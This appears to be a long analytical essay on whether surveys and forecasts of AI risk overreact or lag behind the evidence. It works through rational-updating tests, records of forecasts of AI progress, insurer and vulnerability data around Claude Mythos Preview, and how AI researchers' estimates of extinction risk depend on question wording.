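The swings are probably both. Individuals tend to overreact to striking news, while the average of a group, and a ranking is a kind of average, tends to move too little. Forecasters have clearly been slow to see how fast AI would improve, but nobody has yet shown that they were slow to see how much harm it would do, because confirmed losses are few and tend to arrive late.

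### Where the two positions differ

The evidence for overreaction includes the managers who hoarded cash after a nearby hurricane and drew it down within two years, and the New York Fed's survey, where most surges shrank within six months. If the swings are overreactions, a forecaster who sees AI's share jump after a month of headlines should discount much of the jump, because part of it will fade without any reassuring news.

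If the swings are late corrections, the estimates were too low before the shock. A danger can grow for years while nobody has a reason to reassess it, until an event forces everyone to look and their estimates jump. The Forum's respondents left disease out of both top fives in January 2019. Anyone who discounted the alarm over Covid-19 because worry about Ebola had faded quickly would also have underestimated disease.

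Both sides can agree on how much the event matters but disagree about whether the earlier estimate was right. Suppose managers put the yearly chance of a serious AI loss at 2%. A competitor's failure, taken alone, justifies multiplying the odds by 1.5, but the managers raise their estimate to 8%. If 2% was right before the failure, the right figure is now 3% and they have overshot by five points. If the right figure had been 6% all along, it is now nearly 9%, and their 8% is slightly too low. The managers give the same answers in both cases, so only outcomes, or a test that uses many forecasts, can distinguish them.

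### Too much movement for too little learning

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a test of rational updating that doesn't require knowing what news a forecaster saw. The test relies on the fact that nobody can predict the next change in a rational forecast. If a forecaster expects tomorrow's forecast to be 30% on average, today's forecast should already be 30%.

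The test uses two quantities. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to zero when the answer is known. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If q is tomorrow's probability, the proof takes three lines:

1. The expected fall in uncertainty is p − p² − (average of q) + (average of q²).
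2. The average of q is p, so this reduces to (average of q²) − p².
3. That is the average of (q − p)², the expected movement.

If the forecaster eventually learns the answer, uncertainty falls to zero, so expected movement over the life of the forecast equals the uncertainty at the start. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. Each happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

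Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a defined AI disaster at 10%, 30%, 15%, 35% and 20% in five successive quarters. The squared changes are 0.04, 0.0225, 0.04 and 0.0225, for a total movement of 0.125. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% should expect a total of only 0.09 before the outcome is known. This forecaster has already exceeded that and, from 20%, should expect another 0.16 by then.

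One path proves little, even though this one looks like a clear case of overreaction, because 0.09 is an average over very different paths. A forecaster who starts at 10% and learns the answer in a single step has a movement of 0.01 nine times in ten and 0.81 one time in ten. In the simplest version of the test, an observer needs a movement above 1.8 to call one path irrational with 95% confidence. If rational forecasters exceeded 1.8 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would push the average above 0.09. At the pace of the example, the forecaster would need about 58 changes to reach 1.8, or more than 14 years of quarterly estimates. A very quiet path can't prove irrationality at all, so one flat series can't show that a forecaster is ignoring a danger.

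The test becomes useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3, or about 24 paths like the one above. They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair, which combine many people's views of a sports match, moved by about the right amount after Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid fluctuations.

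Excess movement can also come from updating too slowly. Forecasters who start too low might climb from 2% to 10% in four equal steps. Their movement would be only 0.0016, but their uncertainty would rise by 0.07 instead of falling. If they did this on many questions, the test would show excess movement even though they had not overreacted.

The test also doesn't work on the risk rankings themselves. AI's share in the New York Fed's survey went from 9% to 30%, 50% and 87%, which would give a movement of 0.22 against a starting uncertainty of 0.08. That comparison isn't meaningful, because no event will ever settle a citation share at 0% or 100%. Augenblick and Rabin proved a similar point about forecasts of quantities. If someone reports only the expected value of a quantity, such as next year's inflation, any sequence of reports could be rational, because an observer can't tell whether a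 given change is large or small.

### Do revisions go far enough?

Another test compares forecasts with what happened. The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko published it in 2015, in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*. They fitted a line through many forecasts:

error = a + b × revision

The error is the outcome minus the new forecast, the revision is the new forecast minus the old one, and b is the slope from regressing errors on revisions. If forecasters use the news properly, their revisions don't predict their later errors, and b is zero. A positive b means they underreacted and should have revised further in the same direction, while a negative b means they overreacted. For professional forecasts of US inflation, b was about 1.2, so when the average forecast rose by one point, inflation tended to come out about 1.2 points above the new forecast.

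Those were averages across forecasters. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Bordalo, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer ran the same test on each forecaster separately and typically found that individuals overreacted to news while the average underreacted.

The two findings are compatible because people don't all learn things at the same time. Suppose ten analysts each expect 100 AI-related insurance claims next year. News arrives that justifies a forecast of 120, and 120 claims follow. Four analysts see the news and overreact, forecasting more than 120, while the other six miss it and stay at 100.

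| | Old forecast | New forecast | Revision | Error | Error ÷ revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four who saw the news | 100 | 130 | +30 | −10 | −0.33 |
| Each of the six who missed it | 100 | 100 | 0 | +20 | n/a |
| Average of all ten | 100 | 112 | +12 | +8 | +0.67 |

Everyone who revised their view overreacted, but the average view still changed too little. An average can lag even if every individual is perfectly rational, so a slow average isn't evidence that people were careless.

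The same thing could have happened on Allianz's list. Managers who heard about a costly chatbot error may have become too worried about AI, while most others had heard nothing and kept naming fires and storms. The global share naming AI would then have been too low in 2024 even though the worried managers were overreacting. It could become too high later, once nearly everyone has heard the news and few have calmed down. The New York Fed's 87% looks more vulnerable to this kind of overshoot than Allianz's 32%, since nearly all the Fed's contacts already name AI.

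### Weak and strong evidence

People may also overreact to some news and underreact to other news. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. The economists argue that people judge the strength of evidence imprecisely, so they treat most evidence as moderately strong.

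Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how that produces both errors. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10% and treats every piece of news as tripling the odds.

| News | True effect on the odds | Correct estimate | Forecaster's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One widely shared story about a deepfake | × 1.2 | 12% | 25% |
| A year of audited losses across an industry | × 10 | 53% | 25% |

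If respondents behave like this, forecasters should distrust a jump that follows a single vivid story more than one that follows a large body of evidence. A jump of the same size could be too big in the first case and too small in the second.

### Much worry, few confirmed losses

The best evidence that concern about AI has run ahead of the facts comes from Allianz, the insurer that publishes one of the rankings. In July 2026, it reported that AI would not be among the most significant causes of loss based on claims alone. Its respondents had ranked AI second among risks for the year ahead, and about half of that year had passed. The report is credible because an insurer has little to gain from playing down a danger it sells cover against.

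Allianz gave two reasons why claims may understate the danger. First, AI probably played a part in some incidents where nobody can prove it. If a criminal uses a language model to write a convincing email and an employee pays a false invoice, the insurer records the loss as fraud. Second, losses usually lag behind adoption. Some claims have started to arrive, particularly against directors accused of "AI washing", or exaggerating what their company's AI can do.

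Both reasons are plausible, but if low losses can always be explained as delayed or hidden, no claims data could show that respondents overreacted. Anyone who relies on the delay should therefore say how many confirmed losses they expect and by when. Allianz expects a substantial increase but gives neither a number nor a date.

### Forecasters who expected too little

The evidence for late correction is stronger, but it concerns a different subject, the speed of AI progress. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of forecasting world events) for probabilities on 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions now have answers, four of which were AI results that surprised both groups.

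| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
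| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results gives about one in 32,000. But the results were not independent, because one underestimated trend would be enough to produce all four. The table is therefore better evidence of a single large mistake than of four separate ones.

These forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, respectively, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Errors about AI haven't always gone the same way either. Open Philanthropy (2023), a funder that reviewed AI forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, cited an earlier check of 64 resolved questions that found weak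 and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress.

Since 2025, most errors in AI forecasts have been underestimates of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
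| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

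Todd chose which forecasts to review and had argued in March 2025 that AI might match human abilities by 2030, but the underestimates include Todd's own. The main exception was leaders of AI companies, who were only slightly too optimistic.

Todd's explanation of the errors describes underreaction well. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one, which was too slow when the new trend continued. Todd also came to see a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as the same amount of progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who counts the first rise as only two points will expect two more points next time, and will then call the next result a leap.

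Forecasters seem to have begun catching up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that a standing panel of experts and superforecasters raised its expectations of AI's impact between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Todd's forecasts also became more accurate after the end of 2025. A forecaster who now adds a large correction for past slowness could therefore be correcting for an error that others have already fixed.

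### Faster progress is not the same as more harm

The fact that most people underestimated AI's progress doesn't show that they also underestimated its dangers. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted no large effects on GDP or employment by now, even though AI's abilities grew much faster than they had expected. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions barely correlated with their views on long-run risks, including their estimates of the risk of human extinction.

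Harm depends on several things besides ability:

expected loss = number of uses × failures per use × share that nobody catches in time × cost of each failure

Suppose a better model triples the number of uses, halves the failure rate and makes work easier to check, which halves the share of failures that go uncaught. Expected losses fall by a quarter, because 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If uses triple but the failure rate and the quality of checking stay the same, expected losses triple. Allianz worries about the second case. It regards errors as inherent in AI systems, so even a low error rate can produce many incidents when companies use the systems widely.

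Deliberate attacks add another complication, because the same AI ability helps attackers break into software and helps its makers repair it. Predicting damage from a forecast of AI progress therefore requires estimating which side will gain more and how fast.

### The test case of Claude Mythos Preview

Few other AI shocks let us compare a new ability with the worry about it and the harm that followed. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026 and called it a "watershed moment for security". Gibson reported that Gartner's respondents ranked AI that discovers software vulnerabilities as the top risk that spring.

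Mythos Preview's hacking ability was real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. The benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that the model could exploit weakly protected systems, but left tests against actively defended ones for later.

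Gartner's top item, however, concerned the discovery of flaws, where the advance was harder to measure. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered participants up to $100 million in free use of its models to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of them with equal funding. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantage in discovery was probably that it wasted less of people's time on false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

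The first figures on actual attacks looked reassuring. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted the flaws that attackers had exploited for the first time, using data from the security firm VulnCheck.

| Measure | Before | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published flaws | Previous half-year | Up 45% |
| Newly exploited flaws | Previous half-year | Up 10%, to 495 |
| Newly exploited flaws as a share of published ones | 1.9% (first half of 2025) | 1.4% |
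| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days |

The 1.9% comes from VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers credited to AI, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. Garrity found only one of the 126 published flaws from Anthropic's programme that attackers had used. He concluded that the effect so far was real but modest, and that people had overhyped AI's role in finding flaws relative to the evidence.

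That conclusion covers only six months, more than half of them before Anthropic announced the model. Attackers often take months or years to use a flaw, as Garrity acknowledged. The figures could also be low because access to the model was restricted, in which case the precaution's success would make the original worry look exaggerated.

The number of published flaws then rose much faster than specialists had forecast. In the middle of the year, the forecasting team at FIRST, an international association of security response teams, found the number running more than 46% above its original forecast. It was on course for roughly 66,000 for the year, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reported that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November. The forecasters had raised their forecast but were still at least 34,000 too low, which is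 the pattern that a positive b describes in Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test. VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI-assisted searching, but credited Anthropic with only 442 of the flaws. Mythos Preview was therefore a small part of what Gartner's respondents feared, and AI tools used by many others were the larger part.

Cornelißen also reported that the exploited share had stayed at about 1.4%, but a constant share of a much larger total means many more exploited flaws. The 495 flaws exploited in the first half of the year imply about 35,000 published ones, which leaves some 65,000 for the following four and a half months. If 1.4% of those were also exploited, attackers began using about 900 flaws in that time, or roughly 200 a month compared with 80 a month before. Google also found that exploitation had grown, by almost 100%, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Vulnerability disclosures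 are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reported Google's finding that flaws discovered by AI were more likely to let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's computer.

Repairs have not kept up either. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 suspected flaws to software maintainers, who had patched 629, or 12%. Attackers with similar tools could find some of the unpatched flaws.

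Gartner's respondents were therefore right that AI would uncover far more flaws, and they said so before the numbers showed it. Garrity's figures made their worry look like an overreaction in the summer, but by November it looked more like an early warning. Whether it deserved to rank first depends on the damage, which a count of exploited flaws doesn't measure. A third of the exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 were in website management systems, many of them in WordPress add-ons, and a single flaw in a bank's payment system could cost more than all of these combined.

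## Do specialists' estimates of AI risk swing too?

AI researchers brought their forecasts for powerful AI forward by more than a decade between 2022 and 2023, but their median estimate of the risk of extinction did not change. This is limited evidence that their views are steadier than those of the executives and investors in the risk surveys. A median of round numbers can stay the same while many people change their answers, and the latest published answers to the same extinction question date from 2023, before most of the executives' swings. Changing the wording of a question has also changed specialists' answers more than a year of AI news did.

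### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts asks researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues to estimate the dates and probabilities of future AI developments. It ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the autumn 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers, or 15% of those invited, responded. AI Impacts' methods *FAQ* still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon".

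The main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone chooses to use them. Each respondent matches three years with three probabilities. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%, the even-chance date. Newspapers report that date as the researchers' forecast. A separate group answers a similar question about when machines could take over every occupation.

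| Round | Respondents | Even-chance date, every task | Even-chance date, every occupation | Median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | after 2116 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the second and third rounds, so comparing them gives a before-and-after test of a salient technology shock. The date for every task came 13 years closer in 14 months, after moving by one year in the previous six years. The new date, 2047, was similar to the answers Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median date for an even chance was between 2040 and 2050. The groups and definitions differed, but specialists' dates seem to have moved later and then earlier again.

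The 13-year shift also reflects a smaller change in opinion than it suggests. In 2022 the average curve reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060. A straight line between those points passes through about 33% in 2047, the year the 2023 curve reached 50%. The estimate for 2047 therefore rose by about 17 points, and probably less, because such curves usually climb fastest early on. Where a curve is nearly flat, a change of a few points can move the date by a decade, much as a few points of citation share can move a risk several places in a ranking. Forecasts for nearer dates moved much less. For the 32 narrower tasks in both rounds, the average date moved one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 dates moved later.

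### How the date can move while the risk stays put

In one version of the extinction question, researchers estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline, so a researcher who now expects powerful machines in 2047 instead of 2060 has no obvious reason to change their answer.

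Even a deadline makes little difference if it is distant. In 2023 Grace's team gave some respondents a version limited to the next 100 years, and the median was again 5%. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that such machines arrive within the century and a 6% chance that they then cause a disaster of this kind. The combined chance is 4.8%. If the chance of arrival rises to 85%, the combined chance rises to 5.1%, and the researcher answers "5%" both times. The question in the last column of the table removes timing altogether by telling respondents to assume that the machines will exist at some point.

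The argument fails if early arrival is itself more dangerous, for instance because governments and companies have less time to prepare. Many specialists think it is. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's estimates for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

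| Median expert's estimate of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progresses slowly until 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progresses rapidly until 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed in their written reasons that speed raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. But even this strong link produces small changes in the overall figure. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the estimate for 2100 would be:

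risk = 2% + 8 points × chance of rapid progress

A forecaster who raises their probability of rapid progress from 10% to 25% has changed their mind a good deal, but their risk estimate rises only from 2.8% to 4%. For that estimate to rise from 5% to 10%, their probability of rapid progress would have to rise from 38% to 100%.

### What a still median hides

The other reason the line is flat is that a median can stay the same when individual answers change. In a group of 100 researchers, 40 might say 2% or less, 20 might say 5% and 40 might say 10% or more. If nine of those who said 5% doubled their answer to 10%, the median would still be 5%, because the middle two answers would not have changed.

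Other summaries of the same AI Impacts data did change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the average estimate fell from 14% to 9%. With 559 answers in the first year and 2,704 in the second, chance differences in who replied are very unlikely to explain the drops. So on this question researchers became less worried in the year of ChatGPT, when two widely signed letters were warning of AI's dangers. Their average estimate on the direct extinction question barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%, but only 149 people answered that question in 2022, so the true change could have been about four points in either direction.

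*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate 2019 survey of similar researchers, in which the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts series. Part of the gap may come from the survey's looser definition of the machines, which had to beat the typical paid worker at 90% of economically relevant tasks instead of everyone at everything.

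The median can also jump when people answer in round numbers. Kestin and Soares polled their Harvard audience before and after the talk on extinction, and the median answer rose from 50% to 70%, although the average rose by only about six points.

### Asking the same people again

All three published AI Impacts rounds are cross-sections, so some of the movement could come from a change in who replied. Panels avoid that problem, but few exist. Zhang's team wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 gave usable forecasts that the team could match with their earlier ones in the same question format.

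In 2016, these 49 people gave powerful machines an even chance of arriving by 2062. Three years later, they gave 2076. The panel's shift was not statistically significant, and the 2019 survey's new respondents gave 2060, close to the 2058 given by the full 2016 group. The panel also underrepresented people who had taken their first degree in Asia, who made up 14% of those who replied and 29% of those who didn't. Among the new respondents, such researchers expected the machines much sooner than those educated in North America. The new respondents did bring some nearer milestones forward, including an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller, from 2059 to 2034. Specialists can evidently expect more from AI in the near term without expecting powerful machines any sooner.

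LEAP is much larger, and in spring 2026 it repeated a question for the first time. Panelists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a seven ("technology of the decade"), electricity an eight ("technology of the century") and agriculture a nine ("technology of the millennium"). They had first done so in the summer of 2025. These are the average expected levels among people who answered both times, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported them:

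| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved twice as far as experts and closed about half of the gap between them. They also had more to correct, since Todd found that they had underestimated recent AI progress more than the experts had. The experts' rise was less than a third of the 2025 gap between experts and the public.

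Individual forecasts moved more than the averages. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, 15% (about 40 people) raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% (about 29) lowered theirs by as much, so most of their movement cancelled out. A panel can show this because it follows the same people over time, whereas repeated cross-sections would have shown only a small rise.

Panelists answered the LEAP survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026, starting 13 days after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. While the survey was open, the evaluation group METR reported that Mythos could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about three hours, double the length that the best model had managed when the survey opened. The specialists saw the same shock as the risk managers who put AI first on Gartner's list that spring, yet they moved by a fifth of a level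 over the whole nine months. However, they were judging AI's importance in 2040, and one model's release is weak evidence about that. In the next wave, some of those who expected governments to restrict an AI release soon did cite Anthropic's decision as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived.

These estimates measure how important specialists expect AI to be, which covers cures as well as catastrophes. The panel's first estimates of catastrophe date from the ninth wave, in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth wave, which asked about health, wealth and life satisfaction. LEAP has shown that specialists' view of AI's impact moved a little, but it has not yet tested whether their view of its dangers moves too.

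### Specialists who disagree with each other

The differences between groups of specialists are far larger than any of these changes. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median expert put the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as much. Few participants changed their minds, although they had months to persuade each other and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on the questions resolved so far, so their record doesn't settle which group was right.

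Nobody has asked the same participants the extinction question again in a way that would show a trend, but LEAP's ninth wave allows a rough comparison for a lesser disaster. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. LEAP's experts gave 2% or 10%, depending on how fast AI progresses, so their overall figure should lie between those two, below the 2022 estimate. The experts were different people, so this doesn't prove that worry has fallen, but it shows no sign of a surge.

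The order of the groups reverses for smaller events. The median superforecaster on the panel gave a 70% chance that a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the public gave 35%. Superforecasters seem to think AI could cause serious harm but doubt that a serious accident would lead to the end of humanity.

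Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, calculated that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. If experts differ this much, replacing some of them between surveys can easily change the result by more than a year of news does.

Economists disagree with AI researchers even about what the question is. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school regularly polls prominent economists. The Clark Center Forum published Duncan Weldon's *AI Risks* (2026) on 25 September, amid the coverage of extinction. Weldon mentioned the extinction debate, then asked how worrying the scale and concentration of AI investment are and traced how investors' fears had changed over the previous two years. They first feared that AI would not work as well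 as hoped, then early in 2026 that it worked too well and would ruin software companies. By September they were worried about overpriced shares and circular financing, which could alarm an economist who gives extinction no thought.

### When the wording matters more than the year

AI Impacts asks its timing questions in two formats. Half of the respondents are given fixed probabilities and estimate, for example, how many years it will take to reach a 50% chance that the machines exist. The other half are given fixed periods of 10, 20 and 50 years and estimate the probability for each. The two formats should produce the same curve, but in 2023 the first group put the 50% date 17 years away and the second group put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the team gives them equal weight. Zhang's team found the same pattern in 2019, with forecasts 57% shorter under fixed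 probabilities.

This 17-year gap is wider than the 13-year shift, but it doesn't invalidate that shift. AI Impacts used both formats in both years, so the formats could distort the level of the estimates and still give a fair measure of the change. Even the slower group in 2023 expected the machines sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

The choice between tasks and occupations has a greater effect. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet in 2023 the even-chance date for occupations was 69 years later than for tasks. Grace's team could not explain the difference. They point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume no major disruption to science. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had also considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job that would be among the last to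 be automated. Picturing a surgeon may have made full automation seem harder. The occupation date also moved by 48 years between 2022 and 2023, so a journalist could have reported a shift nearly four times as large from the same survey by citing occupations instead of tasks.

The forecasts also depend on how the organisers combine the answers. The 2016 forecast for every task is 2061 with AI Impacts' method and 2058 with the one Zhang's team preferred. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, an analyst judged that using medians instead of averages would change the results a lot, but had very low confidence that it would improve them.

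Researchers' estimates of extinction risk depend on how the question is worded. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, and another estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would do so. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Yet its median estimate was 10%, against 5% for the broader event, in both 2022 and 2023. In 2023 the averages were 19.4% for the narrower event and 16.2% for the broader one, and chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. Naming a cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely, as the availability heuristic would predict.

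Estimates of rare events also depend on the units people answer in. In an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people who answered in percentages gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by 2100. Others answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of unlikely events with their odds. Their median was 750,000 times lower, or about one in 15 million, according to the 2025 post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Only the second group saw examples, so the examples might have mattered more than the units. The participants were college graduates, as Grace and colleagues note, and specialists who are used to numbers may be less easily swayed.

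| What changed in the question | Difference it made | Change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed years instead of fixed probabilities | 17 years later | 13 years earlier |
| Every occupation instead of every task | 69 years later | 48 years earlier (occupations) |
| Loss of control named as the cause of extinction | Median 10% instead of 5% | None in either median |
| "1 in X" with examples instead of percentages | About 750,000 times lower (college graduates) | n/a |

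LEAP has also had trouble with wording. In its first wave, the institute asked panelists what share of their colleagues would later say that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, but presented the answers as the probability of each outcome. A panelist who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects two colleagues in ten to call it slow, would answer "20%" for slow while believing that slow progress has almost no chance of happening. After critics pointed this out, the institute revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

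*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and let them say in their own words what worried them most. Responsible AI UK's summary, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its title with "Our survey suggests not". This is compatible with the 5% estimate, because a researcher may give extinction one chance in 20 and still worry most about misinformation, which 86% of Grace's respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. The open question measures how often researchers cite a worry, while the 5% is a probability estimate. AI Impacts has also criticised the methods of O'Donovan's survey, noting that only 4% of those invited replied.

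### Steadier than executives?

The executive surveys report shares of respondents, so a fair comparison needs shares from the AI Impacts surveys too, rather than medians. The table shows the factor by which the odds changed in each half-year, as in the earlier comparison of surveys. One row uses the researchers' probability for 2047 in place of a share.

| Group and measure | Period | From | To | Odds multiplied by, per half-year |
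|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz respondents who named new technologies | Autumn 2022 to autumn 2023 | 6% | 9% | 1.2 |
| AI researchers' chance of machines beating people at every task by 2047 | 2022 to 2023 | About 33% | 50% | 1.4 |
| AI researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | 2022 to 2023 | 48% | 38% | 0.8 |
| LEAP experts whose likeliest level was "technology of the century" | Summer 2025 to spring 2026 | 38% | 53% | 1.5 |
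| Allianz respondents who named AI | Autumn 2024 to autumn 2025 | 10% | 32% | 2.1 |
| New York Fed contacts who named AI | Spring to autumn 2026 | 50% | 87% | 6.7 |

In the year after ChatGPT, the only period for which both groups have published comparable answers, business people and AI researchers were about equally calm. The executives' big swings came in 2025 and 2026. LEAP's experts moved more slowly in those years, at most about two thirds as fast as Allianz's respondents in log odds, though their question was about importance rather than risk. The specialists therefore look somewhat steadier, but we don't yet have their answers to a risk question for 2025 and 2026, the years that matter most. Part of the difference also comes from turnover among respondents, which affects the executive surveys but not LEAP's matched panelists.

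It is more doubtful that the steady 5% reflects knowledge. AI Impacts found that the median was also 5% among researchers who had thought little or hardly at all about the social effects of superhuman machines. The group presents this as evidence that worried people did not skew the sample, in reply to criticism such as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. It is good evidence of that, but it also means that people who had barely considered the subject gave the same number as the whole profession, as did the college graduates who answered in percentages. A figure that people reach with so little thought is probably a conventional way of saying "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

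Foresight cannot explain why researchers' risk estimates stayed steady either. If they had foreseen the recent progress, their forecasts of when AI would reach particular milestones would have stayed steady too, but those jumped. In 2023 they still expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and it solved one in under three.

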